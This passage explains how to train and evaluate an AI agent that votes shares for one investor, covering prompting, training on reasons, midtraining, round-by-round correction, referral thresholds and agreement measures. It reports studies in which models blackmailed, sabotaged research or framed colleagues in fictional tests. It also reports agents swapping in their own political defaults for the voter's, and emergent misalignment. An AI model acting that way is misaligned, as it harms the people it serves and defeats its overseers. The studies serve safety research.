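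For the delegate role, the prompt asked how the person would vote. For the trustee role, the model scored how good each outcome would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and the long term. Software combined the scores:

*U*(yes) = α × short-term score if yes + (1 − α) × long-term score if yes

It calculated *U*(no) in the same way and voted for the option with the larger *U*. A second version scored six five-year periods and multiplied each score by one more factor of α than the one before, so a small α heavily discounted the distant future.

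One invented voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted no on universal healthcare. It scored "yes" at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and "no" at 75 and 50. If the short term counts for 80%, "no" wins by 70 to 58. If it counts for 20%, "yes" wins by 67 to 55.

This is how often the votes on contested subjects matched the model's own default, which the researchers found by asking each model for its opinion without mentioning a voter:

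| | Delegate | Trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |

The defaults leaned liberal, so votes changed most for the voters furthest from them. On subjects with an expert consensus, the trustees generally moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to almost 100%. But GPT-4o mini moved slightly away from the experts on average, apparently because its answers on some subjects depended on the phrasing.

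Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees gain expertise where experts agree and bias where they don't. They can't separate the two effects with their data, because the models' defaults already matched the expert view on nearly every consensus question. A trustee that only drifted towards its default would have improved just as much.

Some of the shift on contested subjects may not be bias either. Several of the policies offered a direct benefit, such as a pension or free healthcare, and a model asked whether a pension would be good for a poor voter will usually answer yes, whatever its political bias. That explanation fits immigration less well, where support for an increase rose from 59% to 92%. Since the voters were invented, nobody could check the delegates' votes against real ones.

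For Calder, the experiment is a reason to word the agent's instructions carefully. A prompt to "consider her long-term interests" can lead the model to use its own idea of those interests. A strict delegate still needs a default for proposals her record doesn't cover, such as the motion to publish emissions and halve them.

Anthropic's researchers think something similar happened when they trained Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. Nearly all the relevant safety training had been ordinary chats, but in the tests the model acted as an agent with tools. The researchers concluded that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model reverted to patterns from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved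 worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. By the same logic, an agent trained only on routine motions would be most likely to revert to its defaults on an unusual one.

### Training on her own reasons

Calder's reasons for her vote give the agent evidence that the vote alone does not. For the report on the auditor's fees, she might write: "Shareholders can't judge the auditor's independence without knowing what it earns from the company. Publishing the figure leaves management free." The developer trains the agent to answer with these sentences, followed by her vote, "for".

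The order of the reason and the vote matters because a language model writes from left to right. The model can use the reason to choose its vote only if the reason comes first.

The report rule gives the right vote here, but it doesn't help the model predict these sentences. To predict them, the model has to pick up on what shareholders can't see and whether management stays free. When the supplier proposal comes up, the agent should then start by writing about what shareholders don't know, which makes a vote in favour more likely.

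The best recent evidence that reasons help comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague, and it did so 22% of the time. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved properly, but this only reduced the rate to 15%.

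Next they generated new answers with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the AI's role and to be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training the model on the answers. The new answers contained the same decisions but were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and about three times as much text of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

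A different dataset, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, matched the larger set's result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, so the quality of the explanations seems to have mattered a lot.

These experiments are about a model's general conduct, not one person's votes. The better answers may also have differed in more than their reasons, since the extra instruction could have changed their tone and caution too. And the reasons came from a model, whereas Calder's need to be her own. (In the ETH Zurich study, invented arguments with the wrong political slant made some agents worse.)

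The developer could test this directly with little effort by training one agent on a hundred of Calder's votes and another on the same votes with her reasons, then comparing them on held-out votes. A third agent, trained with the reasons shuffled between proposals, would be a useful control. If it did as well as the agent trained with the correct reasons, any benefit from adding reasons would have come from something other than their content, such as the extra writing before each vote.

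### Training on documents that explain the principles

A developer can also teach the principles before the agent sees any votes. AI laboratories do this with the written specifications of how they want their models to behave, and often call the method midtraining because it comes between the original training and the later training on examples. For Calder it would work like this:

1. The developer expands her page of principles into a fuller explanation, with the purpose of each principle, its exceptions and its rank.
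2. A language model turns the explanation into many documents, such as letters, articles and case studies, that describe how Calder's agent votes and why.
3. The developer trains the agent to predict the text of these documents, just as in its original training.
4. The agent then trains on her votes, with her reasons.

The documents are meant to settle which rule the agent learns from ambiguous votes. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this. In its invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which ranks crews by factors such as skill and how few runs they have had, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies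 on the same 8,192 examples, in which the crew ranked first by the charter was always also the cheapest.

When the researchers gave the models new cases where the two motives conflicted, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The copies had learned different rules from the same examples because of what each had read beforehand.

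The effect was fragile, however. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive, the charter copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit copy's rate fell to 46%. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only these 164 distinguished between them. Calder could easily cast two careless votes in a hundred, but they should do less damage in a well-designed record, where many votes would distinguish between rules. The result also suggests that a modest number of well-chosen votes can have more effect than a large number of documents.

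Another of their experiments is relevant to principles that rarely come up in votes. The charter had seven clauses, and the researchers trained models on examples that demonstrated only five. The models learned those five fully whether or not they had read the documents. For the other two clauses, reading the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents only described those two clauses, without worked examples. If Calder's record contained no votes on limiting large holders, the agent would probably learn that principle only partly from documents about it.

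These results come from an artificial task, and the researchers ran most versions only once. Work at the laboratories gives a similarly mixed picture:

- Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about Anthropic's constitution with stories about well-behaved AIs, and the rate of blackmail in their test fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.
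- A team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits and then on example chats. The chats helped on all four of its safety tests and the documents on most of them. The team spent many weeks getting no benefit from documents, and its early attempts often damaged the model's other abilities.
- OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a largely negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on as many about AIs that behave badly. After training in reasoning, the two copies scored about the same on realistic agent tasks.

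OpenAI's documents told stories about AIs making good or bad choices, and the researchers say that other material, such as explanations of a specification, might work better. The choice of material could explain why OpenAI's result differed from Anthropic's, but the models and tests also differed. None of these laboratories was trying to reproduce one voter's judgement.

Google DeepMind's team suspects that a good source document explains how to trade one trait off against another and when not to follow it. In documents the team generated from a short list of traits, those traits tended to be forced into situations where they didn't belong. Calder's text includes some of what the team recommends, such as the ranking in item 4 and the open question in item 5.

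The documents can't add to what Calder has told the developer. As with invented votes, the model writing them may also fill gaps in her page with its own defaults. It makes sense to collect her reasons first and try document training only if the agent keeps ignoring a principle in its prompt.

### When the lesson spreads too far

The agent may learn too narrow a rule, but fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour well outside the subject of its training data. Kutasov and colleagues saw a welcome form of this effect when training a model on chats advising users on their dilemmas also changed what it did when it acted on its own.

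Google DeepMind's team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it wrote examples in which Gemini did. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". According to the team, a model that sees too many examples of "if X, then Y" can reduce its loss by learning "always Y".

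Calder's agent could make the same mistake with item 5 of her text, which tells it to consult her about proposals that join disclosure to a binding target. If the developer adds fifty examples of the agent consulting her, the agent may start consulting her about political donations too. The record should therefore also include many similar-looking proposals where the agent votes without consulting her.

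The harmful form of this spread is called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly. OpenAI's tests for it, which draw on 2025 work by Betley and colleagues, check ordinary chats for harmful advice, invented facts and power-seeking statements. Citing the same work, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that open models appear much less prone to it than GPT-4o. Training on shareholder votes seems unlikely to cause anything so severe. A milder version is easier to imagine. An agent trained on many arguments for leaving management alone might begin to summarise every proposal in management's favour, and Calder would be relying on those summaries to check the agent's votes.

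Google DeepMind's team now looks for repeated patterns before training. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring features, software merges the lists, and the model then counts how often each feature appears in a larger sample. For Calder's record, the developer could run the same search separately on the proposals she supported and those she opposed, and the word "report" would immediately stand out.

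Deleting the affected examples may not be enough. The team filtered out training answers that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise, but after retraining, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell only from 52% to 41%. It is safer to write proposals that break the pattern, such as a binding motion with "report" in its title.

### Reasons that don't explain the vote

Training on reasons works best if they are the real ones. People can sincerely give a reason that isn't what moved them, and Chen and colleagues noted that people can even explain choices they never made. Calder might write that she opposed the plastic-bottle ban because packaging is a business choice, when she really opposed it because she dislikes the campaign group behind it. The agent would then learn from her stated reason to support a disclosure motion from the same group, which she might vote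 against.

An agent's reasons can be just as misleading. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the charter copy that had switched to the cheapest crew said it preferred following rules to making a profit about as often as the copy that did follow the charter. Some models that reasoned before answering quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them. Google DeepMind's early models could also list the traits in their documents before they reliably acted on them.

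Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link. Their models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test. Still, reciting Calder's principles, or citing the right one beside each vote, doesn't show that an agent votes by them. Later tests can check this by changing what the reason refers to and seeing whether the vote changes.

The developer can check Calder's reasons against her other votes. If she says she opposed the bottle ban because businesses should choose their own packaging, she should also oppose a packaging rule from a sponsor she likes. If she supports that rule, the developer can show her both votes and ask which one she stands by.

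## Correcting the agent round by round and letting it refer votes back

Even with her reasons in the record, Ruth Calder's agent will probably come out of its first training with a few wrong rules. She can find them by voting on new proposals herself and looking at where she and the agent differ. One round of correction goes like this:

1. The agent votes on a batch of new proposals, say sixty. The developer stores each vote with the agent's confidence and shows Calder neither.
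2. The developer picks about twenty-five of the sixty, some because the agent was unsure and some at random. Calder votes on these and writes her reasons.
3. Software lists the disagreements, and Calder and the developer sort them by cause.
4. They amend the voting record, the written principles or both.
5. The developer retrains the agent on the whole record, starting again from the original model. For an agent that runs on a prompt, the developer updates the prompt instead.
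6. The new agent votes on a fixed test set that no round has trained on, and the developer compares its score with the earlier ones.

If the developer also uses those scores to decide which round's agent to keep, the final result should come from a second test set, because the best of several scores tends to overstate how well the chosen agent performs.

Step 3 takes the most judgement, since a disagreement can have four causes:

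| Cause | Example | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is wrong | It opposes publishing suppliers' names because the title lacks the word "report" | Add her vote and reason, with a few similar proposals |
| Calder slipped | She misread a motion to end a founder's extra votes and opposed it | Replace her first vote with a more careful one |
| A principle is missing | She supports holding the annual meeting in person, which her principles don't cover | Add a principle and collect votes on it |
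| Calder changed her mind | After a fatal accident at one of her companies, she supports binding safety rules | Amend her second principle and review the old votes it affects |

To tell these apart, the developer can show Calder the proposal again a week later, still without showing her the agent's vote. If she reverses herself, her first vote was probably a slip. If she votes the same way and her written principles support that vote, the agent is wrong. If her principles don't support it, either they have a gap or her views have changed, and her older votes on similar proposals should show which. The developer should also repeat some proposals on which she and the agent agreed, or she will soon realise that being asked twice means the agent disagreed with her.

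Asking twice becomes more important as the agent improves. Suppose the agent gives Calder's considered vote 90% of the time, and she slips on 5% of proposals, independently of the agent. Out of 100 proposals, only the agent is wrong on 9.5 and only Calder is wrong on 4.5, so about a third of their disagreements are her mistakes. If the agent improves to 97%, only the agent is wrong on 2.9 and only Calder on 4.9, so a developer who trained the agent on every correction without asking her again would mostly be training it on her mistakes.

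### Why Calder votes first

Reading the agent's votes and changing the ones she disliked would be quicker for Calder, but she would probably change too few. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this kind of review with 410 paid annotators, who tagged quotations from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. In the main experiment, five people tagged each of 200 quotations, either unaided or with GPT-4's suggested tags.

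When people worked unaided, the majority's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, even when the screen said the tags came from an AI. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 quotations to 19. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident in their answers.

Reviewing in this way would also spoil any test of the agent. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided tags and 0.79 against tags from people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4 itself hadn't changed. Calder might resist suggestions about her own views more firmly than the annotators did, because they were interpreting strangers' words with an unfamiliar list of themes. But she would be most open to influence on proposals where she is undecided, and those are where her corrections matter most.

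She should also write her reason before seeing the agent's. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political propositions, then received a paragraph that a model had written from their input and were asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly slightly. Some unedited paragraphs may have been accurate, but a developer can't treat an unedited reason as proof that Calder holds it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memory for ideas and began judging the ones it offered. It also cites earlier experiments in which biased models changed what people wrote and what they believed afterwards.

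Voting first protects each vote, but Calder could still drift towards the agent over months of reading its explanations. To check for this, the developer can choose a random half of the proposals and reveal the agent's votes only on those, each time after Calder has voted. A year later, she votes on all the proposals again. If she has moved towards the agent more on the half where she saw its votes, the agent has probably influenced her.

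### When earlier actions shape later ones

Correcting an agent on its own work matters most when its actions determine what it faces next. The classic method is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed for programs that learn to copy an expert (*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, 2010).

One of their tests used a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. A program trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because a good driver rarely gets into trouble and the laps therefore included few examples of getting out of it. With DAgger, the program drove and the human supplied the correct steering for the situations it got into. The researchers added these corrections to the earlier data, retrained the program on all of it, and repeated the process. After 15 rounds, the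 program never fell off.

Ross and colleagues also give limits on how much worse than the expert a learner can do over *T* steps, if each step costs at most 1:

Plain imitation: extra cost ≤ *T*² × ε

Learner trained on its own situations: extra cost ≤ *u* × *T* × ε

In the first formula, ε is the learner's error rate in situations the expert gets into. One mistake can put the learner somewhere unfamiliar, where it may get every remaining step wrong. The *T*² arises because the learner has *T* chances to make such a mistake and can lose up to *T* steps each time. In the second formula, ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 20 steps, an error rate of 2% and *u* equal to 1, the limits are 8 and 0.4. DAgger comes within a constant of the second limit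 after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *u* × *T*.

The second limit is better only if the agent can recover from mistakes. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears. Some version of the model must also be able to match the expert across all the collected situations. The proof for DAgger also assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which large neural networks don't have, so the limit can guide expectations for a language model but isn't guaranteed to hold.

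Plain imitation may also be better than the first formula suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that its shortfall from the expert's performance can be limited to growth in proportion to *T*, without further questions to the expert, if training uses the log loss from supervised fine-tuning. Their result requires a model that can represent the expert exactly and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, which Calder doesn't. For inconsistent experts, they show that growth with *T*² is unavoidable in general, though recoverable mistakes again help.

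Most of this hardly matters for separate votes. How the agent votes on one company's auditor doesn't affect what another company proposes, so errors don't compound, and a 2% error rate over twenty votes gives 0.4 expected mistakes. Ross and colleagues' handwriting test is a fair parallel. Their program read words letter by letter and used its guess at one letter as a clue to the next. Only that clue depended on earlier guesses, so errors compounded little, and DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. New proposals still help the agent if they differ from the simulated ones, whether or not the agent voted first.

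Negotiation is different because the agent's earlier moves can put it in a position that Calder's record doesn't cover. Suppose it discusses the share-issue motion with other shareholders' agents over twenty messages, and in the second it agrees to raise the threshold from 15% of the votes to 40%. Calder would never have agreed to that, so her record doesn't show whether the agent should then support a limit that restrains almost nobody or withdraw. She would have to read some of the agent's negotiations and say what she would have done at each point. The same goes for amendments, where support for one change decides which text comes to the final vote.

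In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to language models that act over many turns. They trained two small models to fix software faults. A larger model supplied the right action for every turn and took some of the turns itself, fewer as training went on. The trained models fixed 27.3% and 29.8% of a standard set of real faults, beating the best rival training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. However, the larger model could label thousands of turns, which Calder can't do.

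*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes an arrangement that would suit a person better. The learner begins the task and the expert takes over at a random point, so the expert's actions follow the learner's own history. Calder could take over a negotiation halfway through. If the agent writes its reason before voting, she could do something similar within a single vote by finishing a reason that the agent had started badly. This would give the agent examples of recovering from its own bad reasons, which it doesn't get from training only on hers.

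### The Guardian Angels proposal

A much more ambitious version of the loop comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen (2025), in *Guardian Angels*. His "guardian angel" would be a model trained on one person's emails, chats and other writing until it could predict what they would say. It would have three ways of learning:

- **Continual weight updates.** The model keeps training on new text as it arrives, including the person's corrections, instead of waiting for the next round.
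- **Active questioning.** The model drafts many questions, writes several possible answers to each, and asks the most interesting one. Several separately trained copies could also vote on an action, and their disagreement would show where the model is unsure.
- **DAgger-style correction.** When the model is unsure what to do, it asks the person and trains on the answer.

Voting is one of the angel's intended uses. Like Buterin's stewards, it would handle more decisions than its owner has time for and hand back only those it was unsure about. The idea is untested; in the summer of 2026, Gwern was exploring a first prototype built on his own writing, and the essay reports no results from it.

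Gwern argues that putting information about a person in the prompt isn't enough. Corrections don't change the model's weights, so they are lost unless somebody adds them to the instructions, and longer instructions can backfire. He thinks examples in a prompt mostly help a model find behaviour it has already learned, so prompting wouldn't work for unusual people. His evidence is that chatbots can't imitate his style even with 100,000 tokens of his writing in the prompt. He also expects a model with a fixed identity to resist hostile instructions in what it reads, much as a person can read a fraudulent email without obeying it.

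The first argument is weak for a voter like Calder, whose principles and votes fit in a prompt that she can correct at any time. Gwern notes that models often use information better from the prompt than from fine-tuning. He also suggests that the main differences between people might amount to only kilobits, which would support asking good questions rather than changing the weights. The second argument is based on prose style, which is much harder to copy than a yes-or-no vote, though the German party results suggest that training can overcome a strong model default. Gwern offers the third argument as speculation, but if true it would matter a great deal, because proposals contain text by people who want Calder's vote.

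DAgger also doesn't fully support his claim that an agent that learns the right answer after each error "need never make it again". Ross and colleagues guarantee only a low average error rate, and only if the model is capable of matching the person. An agent could learn Calder's answer on one founder and still get the next founder wrong.

Other systems carry corrections forward without changing the weights. The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps an explicit memory of the user's preferences, adding new ones and revising outdated ones. *COPE* (2026) trains only a short string of numbers for each user, which is placed before the text so that a frozen model better predicts that user's written feedback. *UPSHIFT* (2026) compares the model's internal numbers before and after feedback, averages the change over many conversations, and applies that average when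 the model answers new questions. None of the three was tested on voting. The explicit memory has the advantage that Calder could read it.

The guardian angel would also be expensive. Gwern estimates that continual training costs more than three times as much as ordinary use, or more than six times with three copies, and advises designers to aim for a system costing over $1,000 a month. That is too much for most private investors. Retraining after each batch of corrections would give Calder most of the benefit.

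### Referring votes back

Between rounds, the agent has to decide which real votes to cast and which to refer to Calder. Under item 5 of her text, it must refer every proposal that joins disclosure to a binding target, however sure it is. For other proposals, it decides based on how confident it is.

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it agrees with Calder on 80% of the votes to which it gives 80% confidence. Suppose a calibrated agent considers 100 proposals. On 50 of them its confidence is 98%, on 20 it is 90%, and on ten each it is 80%, 70% and 60%. The developer can then choose a threshold below which the agent refers the vote:

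| Threshold | Votes referred | Votes the agent casts | Of these, votes matching hers | Agreement rate | Wrong votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 88 | 88% | 12 |
| 65% | 10 | 90 | 82 | 91% | 8 |
| 75% | 20 | 80 | 75 | 94% | 5 |
| 85% | 30 | 70 | 67 | 96% | 3 |
| 95% | 50 | 50 | 49 | 98% | 1 |

The first ten referrals prevent four wrong votes, but going from 30 referrals to 50 prevents only two more. If Calder's four hundred votes a year followed this pattern, a threshold of 85% would send her 120 proposals, or four hours' reading at two minutes each. She can set the threshold by comparing the time it takes to read a proposal with the most time she would spend to prevent a wrong vote. If those are two minutes and twenty minutes, the agent should refer any vote with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, which means a threshold of 90%. A vote on control of a company might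 justify a much higher threshold than one on an auditor.

Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) tested referral with real people in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*. They gave GPT-4o the survey answers of 88 online workers and had it predict each worker's answers to 43 more questions, on a scale from 1 to 7. If GPT-4o gave its answer a probability above 75%, the system used that answer. Otherwise, it referred the question to the worker. The workers answered every question before seeing any prediction, so the predictions could not have influenced their answers.

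GPT-4o answered 51.1% of the questions, and its predictions on the ones it referred would have missed by an average of 1.47 points. Its misses were smaller on the questions it was confident enough to answer, but it still missed those by an average of 0.97 points. The study doesn't establish that GPT-4o was calibrated. Its mean confidence on the questions it answered was 89%, but the average miss doesn't show whether it was right 89% of the time. Chan and colleagues also chose the 75% threshold by experiment, and if they used the same answers to choose it, the results may be too favorable.

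A fine-tuned agent is likely to be overconfident. If it has memorised a small voting record, its confidence may be nearly as high on new proposals as on those it was trained on. The developer can correct this using votes held out of training, for instance by dividing the agent's log-odds by a constant chosen so that its confidence matches its accuracy on those votes. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%.

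An agent that reasons before it votes needs a different measure of confidence, because once it has written three sentences in favour of a proposal, it will give "for" a probability near 100% however doubtful the argument was. A better measure comes from having the agent reason from the beginning ten times and counting the votes. If seven of the ten votes are for the proposal, the agent's confidence is about 70%, before any correction.

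When the agent refers a vote, it should send Calder the proposal without a recommendation. This is less convenient for her, but her answer can then go into the record as her own.

### Auditing confident votes

Referral doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes with high confidence. Suppose the agent has learned to support anything called a report, and a proposal titled "Report on closing the coal plants by 2030" would commit the company to closing them. The agent wrongly votes for it with 99% confidence and doesn't refer the vote to Calder. If she reads only the votes it refers, she could use it for years without discovering the rule. Adjusting its confidence to match its accuracy on held-out votes wouldn't help if the rule also gave the right answers on those votes.

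She therefore has to check a random sample of the votes the agent is confident about. If the agent is wrong on 5% of them, the chance that an audit of *n* votes finds at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten votes and 90% for 45. At a threshold of 85%, the agent would cast about 280 of her votes a year, so auditing one in six would be enough and would take her an hour and a half. The developer should mix the audits with the referrals and not tell her which votes are audits, since knowing that the agent was sure could sway her.

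A mistake found in an audit deserves more attention than a mistake among the referrals, because it suggests that the agent applied a wrong rule while confident in its vote. The developer should write several proposals similar to the one the agent got wrong and check whether it repeats the mistake.

### Later rounds

Adding the agent's own votes to the record can reinforce its mistakes. This could easily happen with a design like Kirill's, where the vote goes ahead unless the owner cancels it, if a developer counts silence as approval. In the table above, adding the 70 confident votes at a threshold of 85% would put three wrong votes into the record under Calder's name. The other 67 would teach the agent little, because it was already confident about them. If she later corrected one of the three, the other two might still lead the agent to vote wrongly.

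A record like this could also become more consistent than Calder is. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that models standing in for individual people linked conservatism with opposition to regulation more strongly than the people themselves did. If an agent exaggerates like this and then trains on its own votes, it could reflect her exceptions a little less each round. This evidence is indirect, since the study didn't retrain anything on the models' answers. The developer can easily guard against the problem by keeping the agent's votes in a separate log and training only on votes that Calder cast without seeing the agent's.

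Training only on the newest corrections also risks making the agent forget older lessons. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) tested for this by training one model on 1,500 interactions, with a new user preference after every 500, and reports no catastrophic forgetting of the earlier preferences. But the three preferences complemented one another, so the test doesn't show what happens when a correction conflicts with an older lesson, as binding safety rules would with Calder's second principle. Gwern thinks large models need only a little old data, perhaps 5%, mixed in with the new. With only a few hundred votes, the loop can retrain on the whole record, which avoids the problem.

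Keeping the whole record also causes a problem when Calder's views change. DAgger never discards data, which makes sense if the expert always gives the same answers. After she comes to support binding safety rules, her old votes against them would still be in the record and contradict the new ones.

*SPRInG* (2026) deals with changing preferences by scoring how new each interaction is to the current personal adapter, and fine-tuning only on those that seem to indicate a real change. One surprising vote isn't enough to show that a voter has changed her mind, because a slip would be just as surprising. Three or four surprising votes in the same direction on the same principle are better evidence, and at that point the agent should ask her.

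If Calder confirms the change, the developer should remove her old votes on safety rules from the training data but keep them on file with their dates, in case she changes back. The fixed test set also needs updating, so Calder votes again on the test proposals that the change affects, and the developer scores the agent against both her old and new answers for one round. If the agent's score drops only against the old answers, that would mean it has followed her change. A drop on unrelated proposals would mean that retraining has damaged something else.

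## Measuring how closely the agent matches the person

After each round of training, the developer runs Ruth Calder's agent on the held-out votes and calculates the agreement rate, which is the share of those votes where the agent votes the same way as Calder. A rate of 90% means little by itself, because it could be poor if a much simpler program would have scored 88%, or excellent if Calder agrees with herself only 82% of the time.

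### What the agreement rate hides

Suppose the test contains 100 held-out votes. Eighty are on routine business, and Calder backed the board on all of them. The other 20 are shareholder proposals that the board opposed, of which she supported 12. Here is how two agents and a rule of always following the board might score:

| | Routine votes matched (of 80) | Contested votes matched (of 20) | Agreement rate | Rate if contested votes count five times |
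|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the board | 80 | 8 | 88% | 67% |
| Agent A | 80 | 10 | 90% | 72% |
| Agent B | 74 | 16 | 90% | 86% |

The two agents have the same agreement rate, but Agent A does no better than chance on contested proposals and beats the rule by only two votes. Agent B has apparently learned something about Calder's principles, although it gets six routine votes wrong. A developer can see both results by reporting routine and contested votes separately.

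The last column accounts for some votes mattering more than others. Each vote gets a weight, and the score is the total weight of the matching votes divided by the total weight of all votes. Calder should set the weights before she sees how the agent voted, or she and the developer may drift towards weights that raise its score. The weights could differ by far more than five to one. A vote on whether a founder keeps control of a company in which she has invested a quarter of her savings might matter to her fifty times as much as the choice of an auditor. That one vote could then decide the score, so the plain rate should appear beside the weighted one.

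Some matches are also weak evidence that the agent has learned Calder's principles. If nearly every shareholder would support a motion, an agent can match her on it without knowing anything about her. The most informative proposals are those where she differs from the model's default. But the developer should not score only those, because an agent that always did the opposite of the default would match her on every one.

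### Baselines

The agent should face the same test as several simpler alternatives:

| Baseline | What it would mean if the agent did no better |
|---|---|
| Always give the commonest vote in the training set | It may have learned only which way she usually votes |
| The untuned model, told nothing about her | Its score may come from the model default |
| The untuned model, told her age, education, occupation and politics | It may be voting as a typical person of her kind would |
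| The untuned model with her principles and past votes in the prompt (the in-context baseline) | Fine-tuning added nothing that she could not have put in a prompt |

The comparison with demographics is easy to leave out, and it can completely change the conclusion. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", models set up to answer as particular people would. The people came from a panel of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In 19 new studies, 1,784 of them answered questions such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. Each twin was given its person's earlier answers in the prompt and asked the same questions.

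Most answers were on a scale, so Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average miss divided by the length of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. They also calculated, for each question, the correlation between the people's answers and the twins'. These are the averages:

| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
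|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, but random answers reach 0.629 on this measure because they usually miss by only part of the scale. Twins built from the 500 answers were only 0.002 more accurate than twins built from demographics, and the difference is not statistically significant. The 500 answers improved the correlation more, which measures how well the twins predict which people will give higher answers than others, but at 0.197 it was still low.

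A developer with a single voter can't calculate that correlation, because it compares people with one another. The developer can instead correlate that voter's answers with the agent's across many questions, as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did in the first version of the two-hour interview study described earlier. This correlation is usually much higher, but part of it comes from knowing which answers are popular. An agent that knew only how the average shareholder votes could have a decent correlation with Calder's votes.

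The current version of that study includes a check that would suit her better. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues compared each simulation's survey answers with the person's answers and with those of a model given no information about anyone. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the uninformed model 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, they agreed with the uninformed model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Calder's developer can likewise measure how often her agent agrees with her and with the untuned model. If it agrees more often with the untuned model, it is mostly voting as that model would by default.

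### The noise ceiling

No agent can match Calder on every recorded vote, because she doesn't always vote by her settled view. Suppose she departs from it 10% of the time, by misreading a motion or voting in a hurry, and that each departure is independent of the others. If she votes twice on the same proposal, her votes agree when she follows her settled view both times or departs from it both times:

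0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

She therefore agrees with herself on 82% of repeats. A perfect agent, which always gives her settled view, matches her recorded vote 90% of the time, because that is how often she follows that view. This 90% is the noise ceiling, the best agreement rate any agent could expect. It is higher than her repeat rate because the perfect agent never slips, while she can slip on either of her two votes.

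The developer can't observe the 10% directly, only the repeat rate, *r*. For yes-or-no votes, the calculation runs backwards as

ceiling = (1 + √(2*r* − 1)) / 2

which gives 0.90 when *r* is 0.82. This assumes that Calder is equally likely to slip on every proposal. Suppose instead that she has a firm view on 80% of proposals and votes at random on the other 20%. Her repeat rate is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, and an agent can't expect to match more than 90% of her votes either, although the formula would give 95%. As long as slips are independent, the true ceiling lies between the repeat rate and the formula's answer. If Calder's reversals cluster on the proposals where she reported low confidence, it is probably near the lower figure.

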